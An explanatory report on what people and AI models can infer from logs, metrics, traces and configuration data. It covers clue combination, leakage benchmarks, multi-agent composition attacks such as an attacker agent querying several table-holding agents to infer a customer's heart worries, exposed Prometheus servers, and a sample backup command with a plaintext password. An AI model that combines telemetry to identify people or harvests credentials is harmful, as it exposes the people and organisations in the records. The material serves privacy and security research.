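# What AI Models Can Infer from Logs, Metrics and Configuration Data

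## What is operational telemetry, and why is it treated as harmless?

Operational telemetry is the data a computer system produces about its own operation: logs, metrics, traces, traffic records and configuration data. Nearly every online service produces it, because the people who run the service have no other way to see what its many programs are doing. Telemetry mostly describes how a system handled information, not the information itself. For example, a hospital's monitoring screen shows that the pharmacy database answered in 40 milliseconds, but doesn't show the prescription. Organisations therefore tend to guard telemetry less closely than the documents and messages their systems carry, and they let more people and more outside companies read it.

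Metadata is data about a communication or an action that leaves out its content, such as who was involved, when it happened, how long it lasted and how large it was. People drew conclusions from metadata long before computers. In the First World War, French military intelligence used the call signs and volume of German radio traffic to identify combat groups and to distinguish fast-moving cavalry from slower infantry. Modern telemetry is far more detailed. Until recently, few readers could work through much of it, but that has begun to change now that AI models analyse logs.

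### What the records look like

Engineers usually group logs, metrics and traces together, as *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry does. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies common tools for collecting them. Traffic records and configuration data come from other tools, but engineers also use them when something breaks. An invented clinic whose patients book appointments through a website can supply an example of each.

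A log is a series of time-stamped messages that a program writes as it runs. One line from the clinic's booking program might be `2026-12-01 12:40:07 INFO slot 4471 reserved, request 7f3a, 212 ms`. Programmers choose the wording, so logs mix ordinary phrases with identifiers and scraps of code. The format also allows a programmer to include a patient's name.

A metric is a number that a system measures over time, such as the share of requests that fail or how busy a processor is. For example, `booking_requests_total{site="north", status="200"} 18204` means that the clinic's north site has answered 18,204 booking requests successfully (200 is the web's code for success). One patient's visit can't be picked out of a total like that. But the words in braces are labels, and each label splits the total into smaller ones.

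A trace follows one request through all the programs that work on it. It consists of spans, each of which records when one piece of work started and ended. The durations in a trace might look like this: `gateway 230 ms > booking 212 ms > database 41 ms`. Spans can also include much more than timing. OpenTelemetry's sample span for newcomers includes the page's path, the visitor's network address, and the visitor's browser and operating system versions.

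Network equipment writes traffic records of data exchanged between two machines, such as `12:40:07 203.0.113.24 to 198.51.100.7, port 443, 3,120 bytes out, 18,400 bytes in`. Encryption hides the content of that data, but the times and sizes stay visible, and normally the addresses do too.

Configuration data holds the settings that control how programs run, such as `DATABASE_HOST=bookings-db.internal` or `REMINDER_HOURS=24`. It describes how the system is built more than what it did on a given day.

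### One request and the records it leaves

At lunchtime, a patient opens the clinic's website, picks a dermatology appointment, types a note for the doctor and presses a button. The exchange takes under a second.

| Where the request goes | Record it leaves | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Name server that finds the website | Query log | The clinic's web address, the asking machine's address, the time |
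| The network between patient and clinic | Traffic records at both ends | Both addresses, start time, duration, bytes in each direction |
| Gateway, the program that receives all outside requests | Access-log line and the first span of a trace | The page `/book/dermatology`, browser version, result code, a new request number |
| Booking program | Log line and a span | Request number, slot number, time taken |
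| Database | A span, and a slow-query entry if the answer is late | Name of the operation, duration, sometimes the text of the query |
| Outside company that texts a reminder | Delivery log | Phone number, time, message length |
| Monitoring server | Metrics | Request counts that have gone up by one, processor load, memory use |

The configuration settings determined the request's route, although the request didn't write any configuration data itself. Anyone who has these settings can see which database and texting company the clinic uses. If the programmers were careful, none of these records contain the patient's note. Programmers deliberately include the request number in several of them so that an engineer can link the records of a single request.

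Real systems work in much the same way. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and software send millions of requests a day to AI models. For each request, the gateway writes one line to its access log, recording the user or application, the model, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, the cost, the duration and the outcome. A small program on the same machine sends the line to a log service, and from there it goes to an analytics warehouse. The gateway writes the line even when it refuses the request or the connection breaks halfway. PayPal's engineers chose this arrangement because their earlier one lost records silently. They also keep most details about individual callers out of the metrics and in a store with restricted access, so not all telemetry is openly accessible.

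### Who reads them

In this report, a reader is any person, trained classifier, language model or agent with tools that draws conclusions from a record.

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's tracing system and explains why engineers need broad access to telemetry. A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer who noticed that searches had slowed down might not know which services took part, let alone which one was at fault. Google therefore built tracing into nearly every program it ran in production and gave its developers an interface for writing their own tools to analyze the stored traces.

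Security teams read telemetry to find intruders and to check that programs follow the rules. At Google, they could see from traces whether an application used the required encryption. Finance departments read it too. PayPal uses its usage records to bill each department for what it consumes, a practice called chargeback. Many organisations also send their telemetry to an outside monitoring company. One of these, Splunk, tells customers that no single deterministic method can identify all the potentially sensitive data they export, and that they are responsible for assessing their own systems.

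AI models have recently begun to read telemetry too. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) covers 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 on log analysis with language models, only a handful of them from before 2023. In these papers, models sort raw lines into structured fields, flag odd behaviour, trace failures to their causes and write summaries for the engineer on duty. Language models are attractive partly because they can process logs together with metrics, traces, support tickets, source code and configuration files, which experienced engineers already combine to diagnose faults. A model set up this way receives together several kinds of record that an organisation may have judged harmless separately.

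### The case for treating telemetry as harmless

One reason to treat telemetry as harmless is that designers deliberately keep content out of it. Sigelman and colleagues considered having Dapper record the data that programs pass to each other, which would have helped explain slow requests. They decided against it because engineers who debug performance are often not entitled to see that data. Dapper stored the name of each operation but not the data it carried, unless an application's own developers chose to add something. Makers of other tools draw a similar line. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, keeps ordinary settings in objects called ConfigMaps and passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. Its documentation page *ConfigMaps* describes a ConfigMap as a store for "non-confidential data" and directs anyone with confidential data to use a Secret.

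Telemetry also loses much of its value if people have to wait for it. Google wanted traces ready for analysis within about a minute, and the typical trace reached the central store in under 15 seconds. Requiring each reader to get approval would cancel out that speed during an outage, when nobody yet knows whose records matter.

The volume of telemetry also makes it seem harmless. Logs from different services and customers arrive interleaved, their formats change with each software update, and the few revealing lines are scattered among routine ones. Ma and colleagues describe manual inspection and keyword search as still common but brittle, even for engineers who know the system and are looking for a recent fault. Someone trying to reconstruct one patient's affairs from millions of lines would have a harder job. Sampling further reduces the available data. At Google, tracing one request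 in thousands was enough for many common uses, so most requests did not need to be traced.

Operational telemetry is treated as harmless because people assume that the sensitive data is protected elsewhere, that the rest must be shared widely and quickly to keep systems running, and that nobody could piece it together into anything worth protecting.

Prometheus is an open-source monitoring system that regularly collects metrics from other programs over HTTP. Its *Security model* states that "throughout the Prometheus system, metrics are not considered secret", and it takes the same view of the metadata Prometheus retrieves about which machines and services exist. It also presumes that untrusted users can reach the server's web interface and logs, and can read every measurement in the database. *Prometheus Security*, part of the documentation for the US Defense Department software platform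 Big Bang, makes the same presumption.

In 2018 the Berlin security firm Cure53 audited Prometheus and found that anyone who knew the right address could read a monitored program's metrics without a password. *Pentest-Report Prometheus 05.-06.2018* (Heiderich, Wege et al., 2018) rated the problem low in severity and recommended that only the Prometheus server should have access. The Prometheus team had the finding marked as a false alert and as expected behaviour, arguing that other layers around the software should provide the protection. The auditors accepted the label but wrote that the project's view of security "might be overly optimistic", since nobody can guarantee that every installation sits inside a well-defended network.

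Part of the disagreement was over which software should handle security. Robust Perception, in a post written from the project's side, described how much work passwords, encryption and permissions would involve, and concluded that a monitoring system should leave them to web servers that already handle them well. Prometheus has since taken on some of this work itself. It added built-in encryption of connections in January 2021, according to the software company JFrog, and now supports passwords as well. Its security page also opens with a warning against exposing metrics to the public internet.

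So the sentence about metrics covers only what the software will not hide for administrators, not what an outsider could learn from the numbers. Others have read more into it. JFrog explains the project's old policy by saying that numeric metrics "are not considered sensitive data", which is a much stronger claim, about the data itself. In *Observability Exposed*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, Surana observes that people generally assume metrics are benign, then describes passwords and access keys found in exposed metrics.

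Other parts of the industry are more cautious. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* says that collecting telemetry always risks capturing sensitive information by accident, and it counts data about user behaviour as potentially sensitive, alongside health and financial data. The project leaves whoever installs the tools to decide what is sensitive, because it cannot know this for each setting.

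### Three claims in one

The assumption that operational telemetry is harmless combines three claims, each of which can be wrong on its own: that the records contain no secrets, that nobody can infer secrets from them, and that inference takes too much effort to matter.

At least in principle, someone can check whether the records contain secrets by reading them. If a log line contains a password, a filter can delete it, and most advice on sensitive telemetry concerns such filters.

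Whether a reader can infer a secret from a record depends partly on their auxiliary knowledge, meaning what they already know or can look up elsewhere. The clinic's access log contains no names, but it does contain a time, a network address that points to a town, and a browser version that shows that the phone is old. Each of these is a quasi-identifier, a detail that identifies nobody alone but can single someone out when combined with others. A colleague who saw the patient using that phone at 12:40 could find the request for `/book/dermatology` in the log and infer that the patient had probably made it.

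Filters help less here. A common remedy is to replace each user number with a hash, a scrambled code that a fixed formula computes from the number. OpenTelemetry warns that this may not be enough when the possible inputs are few and predictable. In that case, anyone can recover a user number from the log by running every possible number through the same formula and seeing which result matches.

Filtering out sensitive fields does not prevent every inference. If the clinic's booking page takes longer to load for patients with long medical histories, the durations in the traces give a rough idea of how long each history is, even though no programmer intended this. This is a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that lets an observer learn something secret. The clinic cannot simply remove the durations, because it uses traces to measure them.

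A covert channel is a path not meant for communication that a sender deliberately uses to pass information. For example, an employee of the clinic could agree on a code with an outsider who can read the logs, then time harmless-looking requests to spell out a message. An inspector reading those logs line by line would find only ordinary requests.

Whether the claim about cost holds depends more on who or what analyses the records than on what they contain. If an analyst needs a week to work out one patient's condition from the clinic's telemetry, hardly anyone will bother, and the clinic is fairly safe even though the inference is possible. If a program can do the same work for a few cents, the clinic loses that protection even though its logs haven't changed. This affects old records too, since a log kept for five years can be analysed with whatever tools exist in the fifth year. An organisation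 can therefore be right about the cost when it writes its policy and wrong later, and a review that looks only at the contents of the records would miss the change.

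## How can we tell whether a record leaks or the reader is guessing?

A reader who works out the right person or illness from a log may have relied on information in the log or may have guessed well. An organisation can stop a leak by changing the record, but not a lucky guess. Working out how much a single clue reveals helps to tell the two apart.

### How weak clues combine

Suppose a company has 20,000 employees, and a log without names shows three things about one of them. The person works a shift pattern that 1 in 8 employees share, uses a software build that 1 in 40 have, and connects from a subnet (a block of network addresses) that serves 1 in 25. Separately, the shift pattern leaves 2,500 people, the build 500 and the subnet 800. If the clues are independent, so that people on that shift are no more likely than anyone else to have that build or that subnet, the fractions multiply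 to 1 in 8,000, and about 2.5 people match all three.

The same calculation is easier to extend in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates, so picking one person out of 20,000 takes log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3 bits. A clue that 1 in n people share is worth log₂ n bits. The shift pattern gives 3.0 bits, the build 5.3 and the subnet 4.6, or about 13 bits in total. The missing 1.3 bits correspond to the 2.5 people still on the list, and a habit that two in five employees share would supply them.

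In practice, clues often overlap. Suppose the IT department rolled out the build one office at a time, so that half of the people who have it are on this subnet. Once the reader knows the build, the subnet only halves the list, so it provides 1 bit instead of 4.6 and leaves about 31 people. If everyone with the build were on that subnet, the subnet would add nothing, and about 62 people would remain. Correlation can also make someone easier to identify. Hardly anyone both works nights and has a build meant for day staff, so a person who does stands out more than the separate fractions suggest. Multiplying the fractions gives only a rough estimate, and an exact number requires counting the people who share the combination.

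### The limit on what a reader can learn

Information theory puts a ceiling on this process. Entropy, written H(Y), measures how uncertain someone is about an unknown Y. If Y is the employee behind the log line, and all 20,000 are equally likely, H(Y) is 14.3 bits. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone sees a record X. The difference is the mutual information between the record and the unknown:

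I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

According to the data-processing inequality, no computation on a record can increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write this as I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. Sorting a log, summarising it or passing it through a language model therefore can't make the result contain more information about the employee than the log did.

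The inequality covers only what the reader computes from the record. If the reader also has auxiliary knowledge K, the ceiling becomes I(X,K;Y), which can be far higher than the ceiling for either source alone. For example, the clinic's access log and the colleague's sighting of the patient's phone linked the patient to dermatology only when combined. A language model has a great deal of general knowledge, such as which browser versions run on which phones, so its ceiling may be higher than that of an engineer reading the same log.

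Most readers learn far less from a record than its mutual information would allow. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing. They therefore measure how much a record reduces uncertainty for an observer who can use only a certain set of prediction methods. This equals ordinary mutual information if the set includes every possible method. By this measure, decrypting a message does create usable information. Likewise, the hashed user numbers in the clinic's log are meaningless until someone tries every possible number.

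Adding methods to the set can never increase the reader's uncertainty after seeing the record. But a stronger reader doesn't necessarily gain more from the record, because it may also predict better without it.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in data into structure that a limited observer can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. The same data can look random to one observer and structured to another. One of the paper's examples of data with almost nothing to learn is a configuration file full of random access keys, file paths and hashes. A model can learn few general patterns from such a file, but a thief can still copy an access key from it, so a lack of structure doesn't necessarily make a record safe.

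### Splitting a score into leakage, reading and luck

The ceiling is hard to calculate for real records, so researchers usually test readers instead. They give a reader a record, ask private questions about its subject and count the right answers. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, points out that this count mixes three quantities:

accuracy = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

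The leakage rate is the share of questions whose answers the record supports, and it doesn't depend on the reader. Reading accuracy is the share of those answers that the reader finds. The lucky-guess rate is the share of all questions that the reader answers correctly even though the record doesn't support the answer.

Suppose there are 200 questions about a company and its records support the answers to 60, a leakage rate of 30%. Reader A finds 45 of the 60, so its reading accuracy is 75%. It also answers "no" to the other 140 questions and is right on 56 of them, or 28% of the total. Its score is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.28, or 50.5%. Reader B finds 54 of the 60 and leaves the rest blank. Its reading accuracy is higher, at 90%, but its score is only 27%. If the company then deleted everything that supported an answer, A could still score about 40% by guessing as successfully as before, so its score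 alone would make the clean-up look as if it had barely worked.

Al Ameen tested six readers on sixteen invented firms. The readers were four language models and two versions of Al Ameen's own analyser, which uses rules and statistics to answer from evidence. Each firm had a full set of private facts and 18 months of generated public records, such as filings, job postings and interviews. The test used 128 questions that a competitor or investor might ask, and 1,842 combinations of firm and question had a settled answer. For 56 of the questions, no reader gave a correct answer about any firm. Someone who read nothing and gave the most common answer wherever one was available would have got 479 of the 1,842 right, or 26%.

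Al Ameen also checked the quotations that the language models offered as evidence. Many were accurate but didn't establish the answer.

| Reader | Answers given | Correct | Correct, with exact quotations | Quotations establish the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, no reading | 998 | 479 | – | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 508 | 212 | 156 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 345 | 185 | 98 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 307 | 148 | 90 | 27 |
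| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 55 | 54 | 35 |

Al Ameen concludes that majority guessing accounts for most of every reader's score. This clearly holds for a fuller version of the analyser, which falls back on a labelled guess when it finds no evidence. Of its 512 correct answers, 465 were such guesses. In 359 of those, the guess amounted to "no", for instance when asked whether an acquisition was pending. Firms don't announce the absence of an acquisition, so the record could not have supported that answer.

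The conclusion also fits Llama, but it fits Gemini poorly, because quotations established 35 of Gemini's 55 correct answers. Gemini was the most careful of the four models, but it scored lowest because it mostly declined to answer when the record didn't contain the information.

To measure reading separately from guessing, Al Ameen planted 235 facts in new articles about the firms, so the record was certain to support them. Mistral found 73% of them, Llama 62%, Gemini 58% and Gemma 51%. The analyser found 80%, but Al Ameen had tuned it on those same articles. When another model restated the facts in new prose, the analyser found only 16%, and a later version found 27%.

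Nobody in the experiment labelled which answers the original records supported, so the records' leakage rate is still unknown. The 56 unanswered questions are only an upper bound on the number that no reader could have answered. That count fell from 61 when Al Ameen added one more reader, and a stronger model might lower it again. The firms were synthetic, and Al Ameen had studied them many times while building the analyser.

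The records were also public documents, not telemetry. Al Ameen came closest to telemetry in a side test on the public DNS records of real companies. Other computers use these records to find a company's website and mail servers, and suppliers often ask a customer to publish a verification code in them. The codes and mail settings named 23 suppliers of the software company Palantir, none of which appeared in the company text that Al Ameen had collected. Each entry identified the supplier, so no guessing was necessary.

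### What a guess would have scored

Guessing works better on people than on firms. In a similar test on sixteen invented people, Al Ameen found that the most common answer was right for 52.7% of the questions, compared with 26% for firms. The two tests asked different questions, so this comparison shows only which group is easier to guess about, not by how much. Still, a reader could answer more than half of the personal questions correctly without opening the record.

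A reader can guess accurately from the base rate, which is how common something is in the population. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, imagine an attack that predicts the sex of people in an anonymised data set with 98% accuracy. If the targets are construction workers, and 98% of construction workers are men, the attacker has learned nothing about anyone in particular.

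Francis and Wagner describe a dispute of this kind over the 2010 US census. In 2021 Abowd, defending the Census Bureau in a lawsuit, reported how well an attacker could infer people's race and ethnicity from the published tables, and argued that the data was highly vulnerable. The next year Francis showed that guessing the majority group in each census block did better. Abowd and colleagues then excluded everyone who belonged to their block's majority group. They could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision, but only for 0.3% of the population, so the leak was real but much smaller than the first figures suggested.

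Precision here is the share of a reader's answers that are right, and recall is the share of people for whom the reader offers an answer. A low average score over everybody can hide a small group whom the reader can identify with confidence. It would have hidden the exposed 0.3% here. It would also have hidden the main risk in the well-known linking of anonymous film ratings to named people, where the researchers were highly confident about only 2 of their 50 targets.

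A fair baseline gives the reader everything except the target's own data. Researchers can run the same attack on two data sets that differ only in whether they include the target, and count how much better the attack does with the target included as the leak. For telemetry, this would mean asking a question about one employee, deleting that employee's log lines, and asking again to see how much worse the reader does.

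Published attacks on trained models have often failed to beat methods that don't use the model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares four attacks with imputation, which uses only the known facts about a person to fill in a missing one. Imputation beat three of the attacks and roughly matched the fourth. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) covers attacks that try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. On the usual test sets, simple methods could reliably detect this without looking at the model.

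Many studies report a classifier's AUC instead of its accuracy. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. Giving everyone the majority answer also scores 0.5, however lopsided the population is, which avoids the simplest form of the construction-worker problem. But AUC doesn't measure how rare the positive cases are.

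Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, shows that when intrusions are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. A small computer site might write 1,000,000 audit records a day, of which about 20 come from intruders. A detector that flags all 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would have an AUC of at least 0.999. But it would also flag about 1,000 harmless records a day, so only 2% of the flagged records would be from intruders. To raise that share to two-thirds, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000.

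Axelsson's other example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for an illness that affects 1 person in 10,000. In the company of 20,000, the test would probably flag both sick employees, along with about 200 healthy ones. A manager who trusted a positive result would be wrong 99 times in 100. The test still leaks information, because it cuts the list of candidates from 20,000 to about 200, a gain of more than 6 bits. A reader with other clues can narrow the list further.

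Telemetry also gives a reader many chances to infer the same fact, because systems log the same people every day. Suppose a classifier detects some illness from one day's log with an AUC of only 0.55. If its daily scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, averaging 25 days raises the AUC to about 0.74, and averaging 100 days raises it to about 0.90. Averaging helps much less when the same errors recur every day. If half of the variation in the scores comes from something stable and unrelated to the illness, such as a person's job, averaging any number of days can't raise the AUC above about 0.57. A classifier's AUC on a single day's log is therefore a poor guide to its AUC on a year of logs, which could be much higher or nearly the same.

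### Records that reveal more together

The three clues about the employee could have come from three departments that had each checked their own record and found nothing sensitive. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls the resulting damage a compositional privacy harm and sets three conditions for it. Each step must be lawful on its own, each must be necessary for the outcome, and the whole chain must move information out of the setting where someone shared it, with a real effect on that person. For example, someone confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest repeats it to the person's employer.

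In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) distinguish inference from composition by the number of responses involved. In inference, one response is enough to deduce a hidden fact, while in composition the fact emerges only from two or more. They consider composition the outcome that controls on individual steps address least.

In some settings an organisation can calculate a limit on the total privacy loss from its releases. Under differential privacy, it adds enough randomness to each release that one person's presence barely changes the result, and it can sum the privacy loss over many releases. Pufferfish privacy, a more flexible scheme, lets the organisation specify which secrets to protect and allow for what an attacker already knows. But *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) notes that research results on combining releases are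 generally limited outside differential privacy. Ordinary logs record exact values and have no such privacy guarantee.

In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) study a chain of AI agents. Each agent holds a secret and passes the next agent a message that reveals at most ε bits about the sender's own secret. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that if the secrets are independent and influence later agents only through the messages, the last of N messages reveals at most (2ᴺ − 1)ε bits about all the secrets together, or 31ε for five agents. They interpret this bound as leakage that grows exponentially along the chain.

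The bound is correct but looser than it needs to be. What an agent's message reveals about all the secrets so far has two parts. The first is what it reveals about the agent's own secret, which is at most ε. The second is what it reveals about earlier secrets to someone who already knows the agent's own. By the data-processing inequality, the second part can't exceed what the previous message revealed. Each agent therefore adds at most ε, so five agents leak at most 5ε. Under these assumptions, a system can leak more than any agent in it, but the total grows at most linearly with the number of agents.

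In Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's experiments, small language models answered medical exam questions in chains of two to five. With the largest model, lengthening the chain from two agents to five raised the average estimated leakage per agent from 0.49 to 1.05 and lowered the share of attacks that failed from 42% to 21%. This doesn't confirm exponential growth, because the theorem caps what each agent leaks about its own secret, and here that leakage rose. Training the agents to limit leakage brought the average for five down to 0.14, and 70% of attacks then failed, but the share of ordinary questions that the chain answered correctly fell from 87% to 81%.

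*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests agents that hold separate tables. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has each customer's purchases, and a third has insurance claims. An attacking agent that questions all three can work out that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and is probably worried about his heart. Across 119 scenarios, the paper measures how often the defending agents stopped such inferences and how often harmless requests still succeeded.

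| Defending model | Reasoning step by step | Estimating what the asker is after | Sharing histories and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% stopped, 68.9% harmless succeeded | 88.8%, 57.1% | 86.5%, 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1%, 65.9% | 96.6%, 52.9% | 89.9%, 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5%, 63.6% | 94.2%, 61.6% | 88.0%, 66.3% |

Agents that considered only their own table usually failed to stop the attacker, except for GPT-5. Voting worked well because the agents could see each other's exchanges and any one of them could block an answer. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, so the results don't show how often an attacker would find one unaided. The attacker was also always Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might infer more from the same answers.

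All of these defences rely on an agent that can refuse to answer, so they don't stop someone with a copy of the company's logs from combining the shift pattern, the build and the subnet.

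## What can be read directly from logs and configuration files?

Programs often write user names, addresses and sometimes passwords into their logs as plain text, so someone with a copy of a company's logs may not need to infer them from other clues. Several studies have examined real records to test the claim that telemetry contains no secrets.

### Sensitive details in ordinary logs

Aghili, Li and Khomh (2025), in *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, examined 25 public collections of logs from supercomputers, phones, web servers and other systems. They took 2,000 lines from each and separated the fixed wording from the values that change from line to line. Eighteen kinds of value came up often, including timestamps and room temperatures. They then checked which kinds are protected by privacy laws, and which kinds 58 research papers and 45 professionals who work with logs treat as sensitive.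 None of the laws deals with logs specifically, though the EU's GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA can cover IP addresses.

They concluded that nine kinds of detail are generally sensitive.

| Kind of detail | Collections that contain it | Papers that treat it as sensitive | Professionals who consider it sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 80% | 59% | 86% |
| File path | 72% | 7% | 52% |
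| Identifier, such as a job or device number | 72% | 17% | 43% |
| Host name (a machine's name on the network) | 44% | 5% | 59% |
| Port number (which service on a machine) | 36% | 21% | 34% |
| Configuration details | 36% | 9% | 18% |
| Web address | 24% | 2% | 39% |
| MAC address (a network card's hardware number) | 8% | 9% | 82% |
| User name | 8% | 14% | 20% |

Researchers have concentrated on IP addresses, and 14 of the 58 papers cover nothing else, but host names can be just as informative. One host name in the collections, `proxy.cse.cuhk.edu.hk`, belongs to the computer science and engineering department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Another contains `cn-north-1` and `amazonaws`, which places the machine in Amazon's Beijing data centres. Start-up messages can also contain configuration details. One supercomputer's messages include its processor model and memory sizes, and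 a Linux machine's include the exact version of its operating system.

Aghili and colleagues left timestamps off the list, although every collection has them and 28% of the papers treat them as sensitive. They advise researchers to work on hiding other details instead, because engineers need exact times to find faults. This is practical, but times can still help identify people. For example, the colleague who saw the clinic's patient on the phone at 12:40 needed the time to find the right request.

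The list also leaves out passwords and access keys, which would let a reader log in. Only one of the 58 papers discusses passwords. The list covers details that identify people or describe systems. It also depends on judgement, since the study didn't measure how often a file path or a port number leads a reader to anything harmful.

Details that people consider sensitive often stay in logs. Of the 21 professionals who had experience anonymising logs, 11 said they left some sensitive details in because removing them would make the logs less useful. Only 12 thought their methods protected sensitive information effectively.

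### Finding the details automatically

Companies usually look for sensitive details with regular expressions, which are patterns of characters such as "four numbers separated by dots" for an IP address. In *SDLog*, Aghili, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 41 of these patterns from research papers and three large companies. They tested the patterns on 32,000 lines from 16 public log collections, after labelling nine kinds of sensitive detail in those lines by hand.

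They also built a detector, SDLog, from a small language model that other researchers had trained on program code. It labels each word in a log line as harmless or as one of the sensitive kinds. To test it on unfamiliar logs, they trained it on 15 collections at a time and ran it on the one left out. They then repeated the test after also training it on 100 labelled lines from the left-out collection.

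The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only when precision and recall are both high. The pattern scores are for the best pattern of each kind, run in the most favourable order.

| Kind of detail | Best pattern | SDLog, unfamiliar logs | SDLog, after 100 local lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses, ports and host names | 88.9% for IP addresses, 15.0% for ports, no pattern for host names | 98.6% | 98.4% |
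| File path | 80.5% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| Identifier | 38.0% | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| User name | 48.5% | 84.8% | 98.4% |
| Configuration details | 16.3% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| Web address | 95.1% | 0.0% | 93.4% |
| MAC address | 99.3% | 57.1% | 95.9% |

Patterns work well for details with a fixed format, but small mistakes can make them fail. The only published pattern for MAC addresses found none, because it required the address to fill the whole line. The score in the table is for a corrected version. The pattern for web addresses scored from 17% to 95%, depending on which other patterns ran before it.

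The paper's table shows that patterns did better than SDLog on web addresses and MAC addresses in unfamiliar logs, although the paper describes SDLog as better in every category. SDLog had very few examples of either type of address to learn from. Overall, it found 91.2% of the sensitive details in unfamiliar logs, and 94.6% of what it flagged was correct.

After learning from 100 local log lines, SDLog found 99.5% of the sensitive details. That figure is probably too optimistic for a company whose software changes often, because many of the test lines must have looked much like the lines it had learned from. Logs are repetitive, and the 2,000 lines from the Apache web server, for example, follow only six templates. Even at 99.5%, a log with a million sensitive details would still contain 5,000 after cleaning. Aghili and colleagues also warn that SDLog may miss API keys, the passwords that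 programs use with each other, because its training data contained none.

Someone who steals a company's logs can use the same detector, SDLog, to find the details the company would have wanted to remove. SDLog is free to download and was tested on a PC with an old consumer graphics card. A log's size therefore does little to protect details that appear in it as plain text.

### Monitoring servers that anyone can read

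An attacker often needs only an address to read a system's metrics, whereas reading its logs requires a copy of them. Prometheus, the monitoring system whose makers don't consider metrics secret, collects many of its metrics from exporters, small programs that publish the metrics of a machine or an application on a web page. Aqua Security's *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* reports that a 2024 search with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, found about 296,000 exporters and 40,000 Prometheus servers.

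Aqua's researchers found passwords, access tokens and API keys on some of these servers, but they didn't say how many. The total therefore counts systems that were open to the public, and far fewer may have leaked a password. The one example they named, a server associated with the car maker Skoda, listed the company's subdomains, the paths of its internal web services and the registries where it stored its software, but they reported no passwords on it. Skoda blocked access after Aqua reported the exposure.

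Newer figures come from other scanners, which makes them hard to compare. Bitsight's *Prometheus Node Exporter Global Footprint*, a live count, listed 91,626 exposed node exporters in the United States in September 2026. It gives the US share as 43.81%, which implies about 209,000 worldwide. Node exporters, the most common kind of exporter, report on a machine's processor, memory and disks. Criminal IP's *Securing Prometheus Instances*, from around the time of Aqua's search, counted 165,019 node exporters and 48,769 Prometheus servers. These numbers don't show whether exposure has risen or fallen since 2024, but it remains common.

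Prometheus also has a page that displays its own configuration, but it hides passwords only in settings that programmers have marked as secret in the source code. They had not marked the client secret for Microsoft Azure logins, which is the password Prometheus uses to prove its identity to Azure. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-42151* (2026) explains that Prometheus stored this secret as ordinary text, so anyone who could open the page could read it. An intruder could then pose as the Prometheus server, although the damage would depend on what Azure allowed that server to do.

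According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-42151* (2026), Brett Gervasoni reported the flaw, and the project disclosed and fixed it on 27 April 2026. It affected versions from 2.48.0 onwards and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, but only companies that used this particular login were at risk. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42151* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no attacks using it by 4 May.

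Metric labels can also contain secrets. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-7910* (2026) describes a flaw in Scraparr, an exporter for a family of media-library programs. Scraparr labeled each metric with the name of the program it came from. If the user hadn't chosen a name for the e-book manager Readarr, the label contained Readarr's API key instead.

### What technical details reveal about a system

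Details that aren't secret can still help an intruder decide where to attack. Suppose the clinic's server records this command when it makes its nightly backup:

`mysqldump --host=bookings-db.internal --user=backup --password=Tulip88 patients`

The words after the program's name are its arguments. A reader of this line learns which database software the clinic uses, which machine runs it, which account can copy the data, that account's password, and the database's name, `patients`. A filter that removed the password would leave the other details readable.

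Linux can record every such command through its kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to start other programs, open files or reach the network. Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) collected these records during simulated attacks for *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*. They warn that each record of a program starting includes its full arguments, along with user IDs, file paths and network addresses. Records made during a real attack also show which machines the intruder controls and which defences failed.

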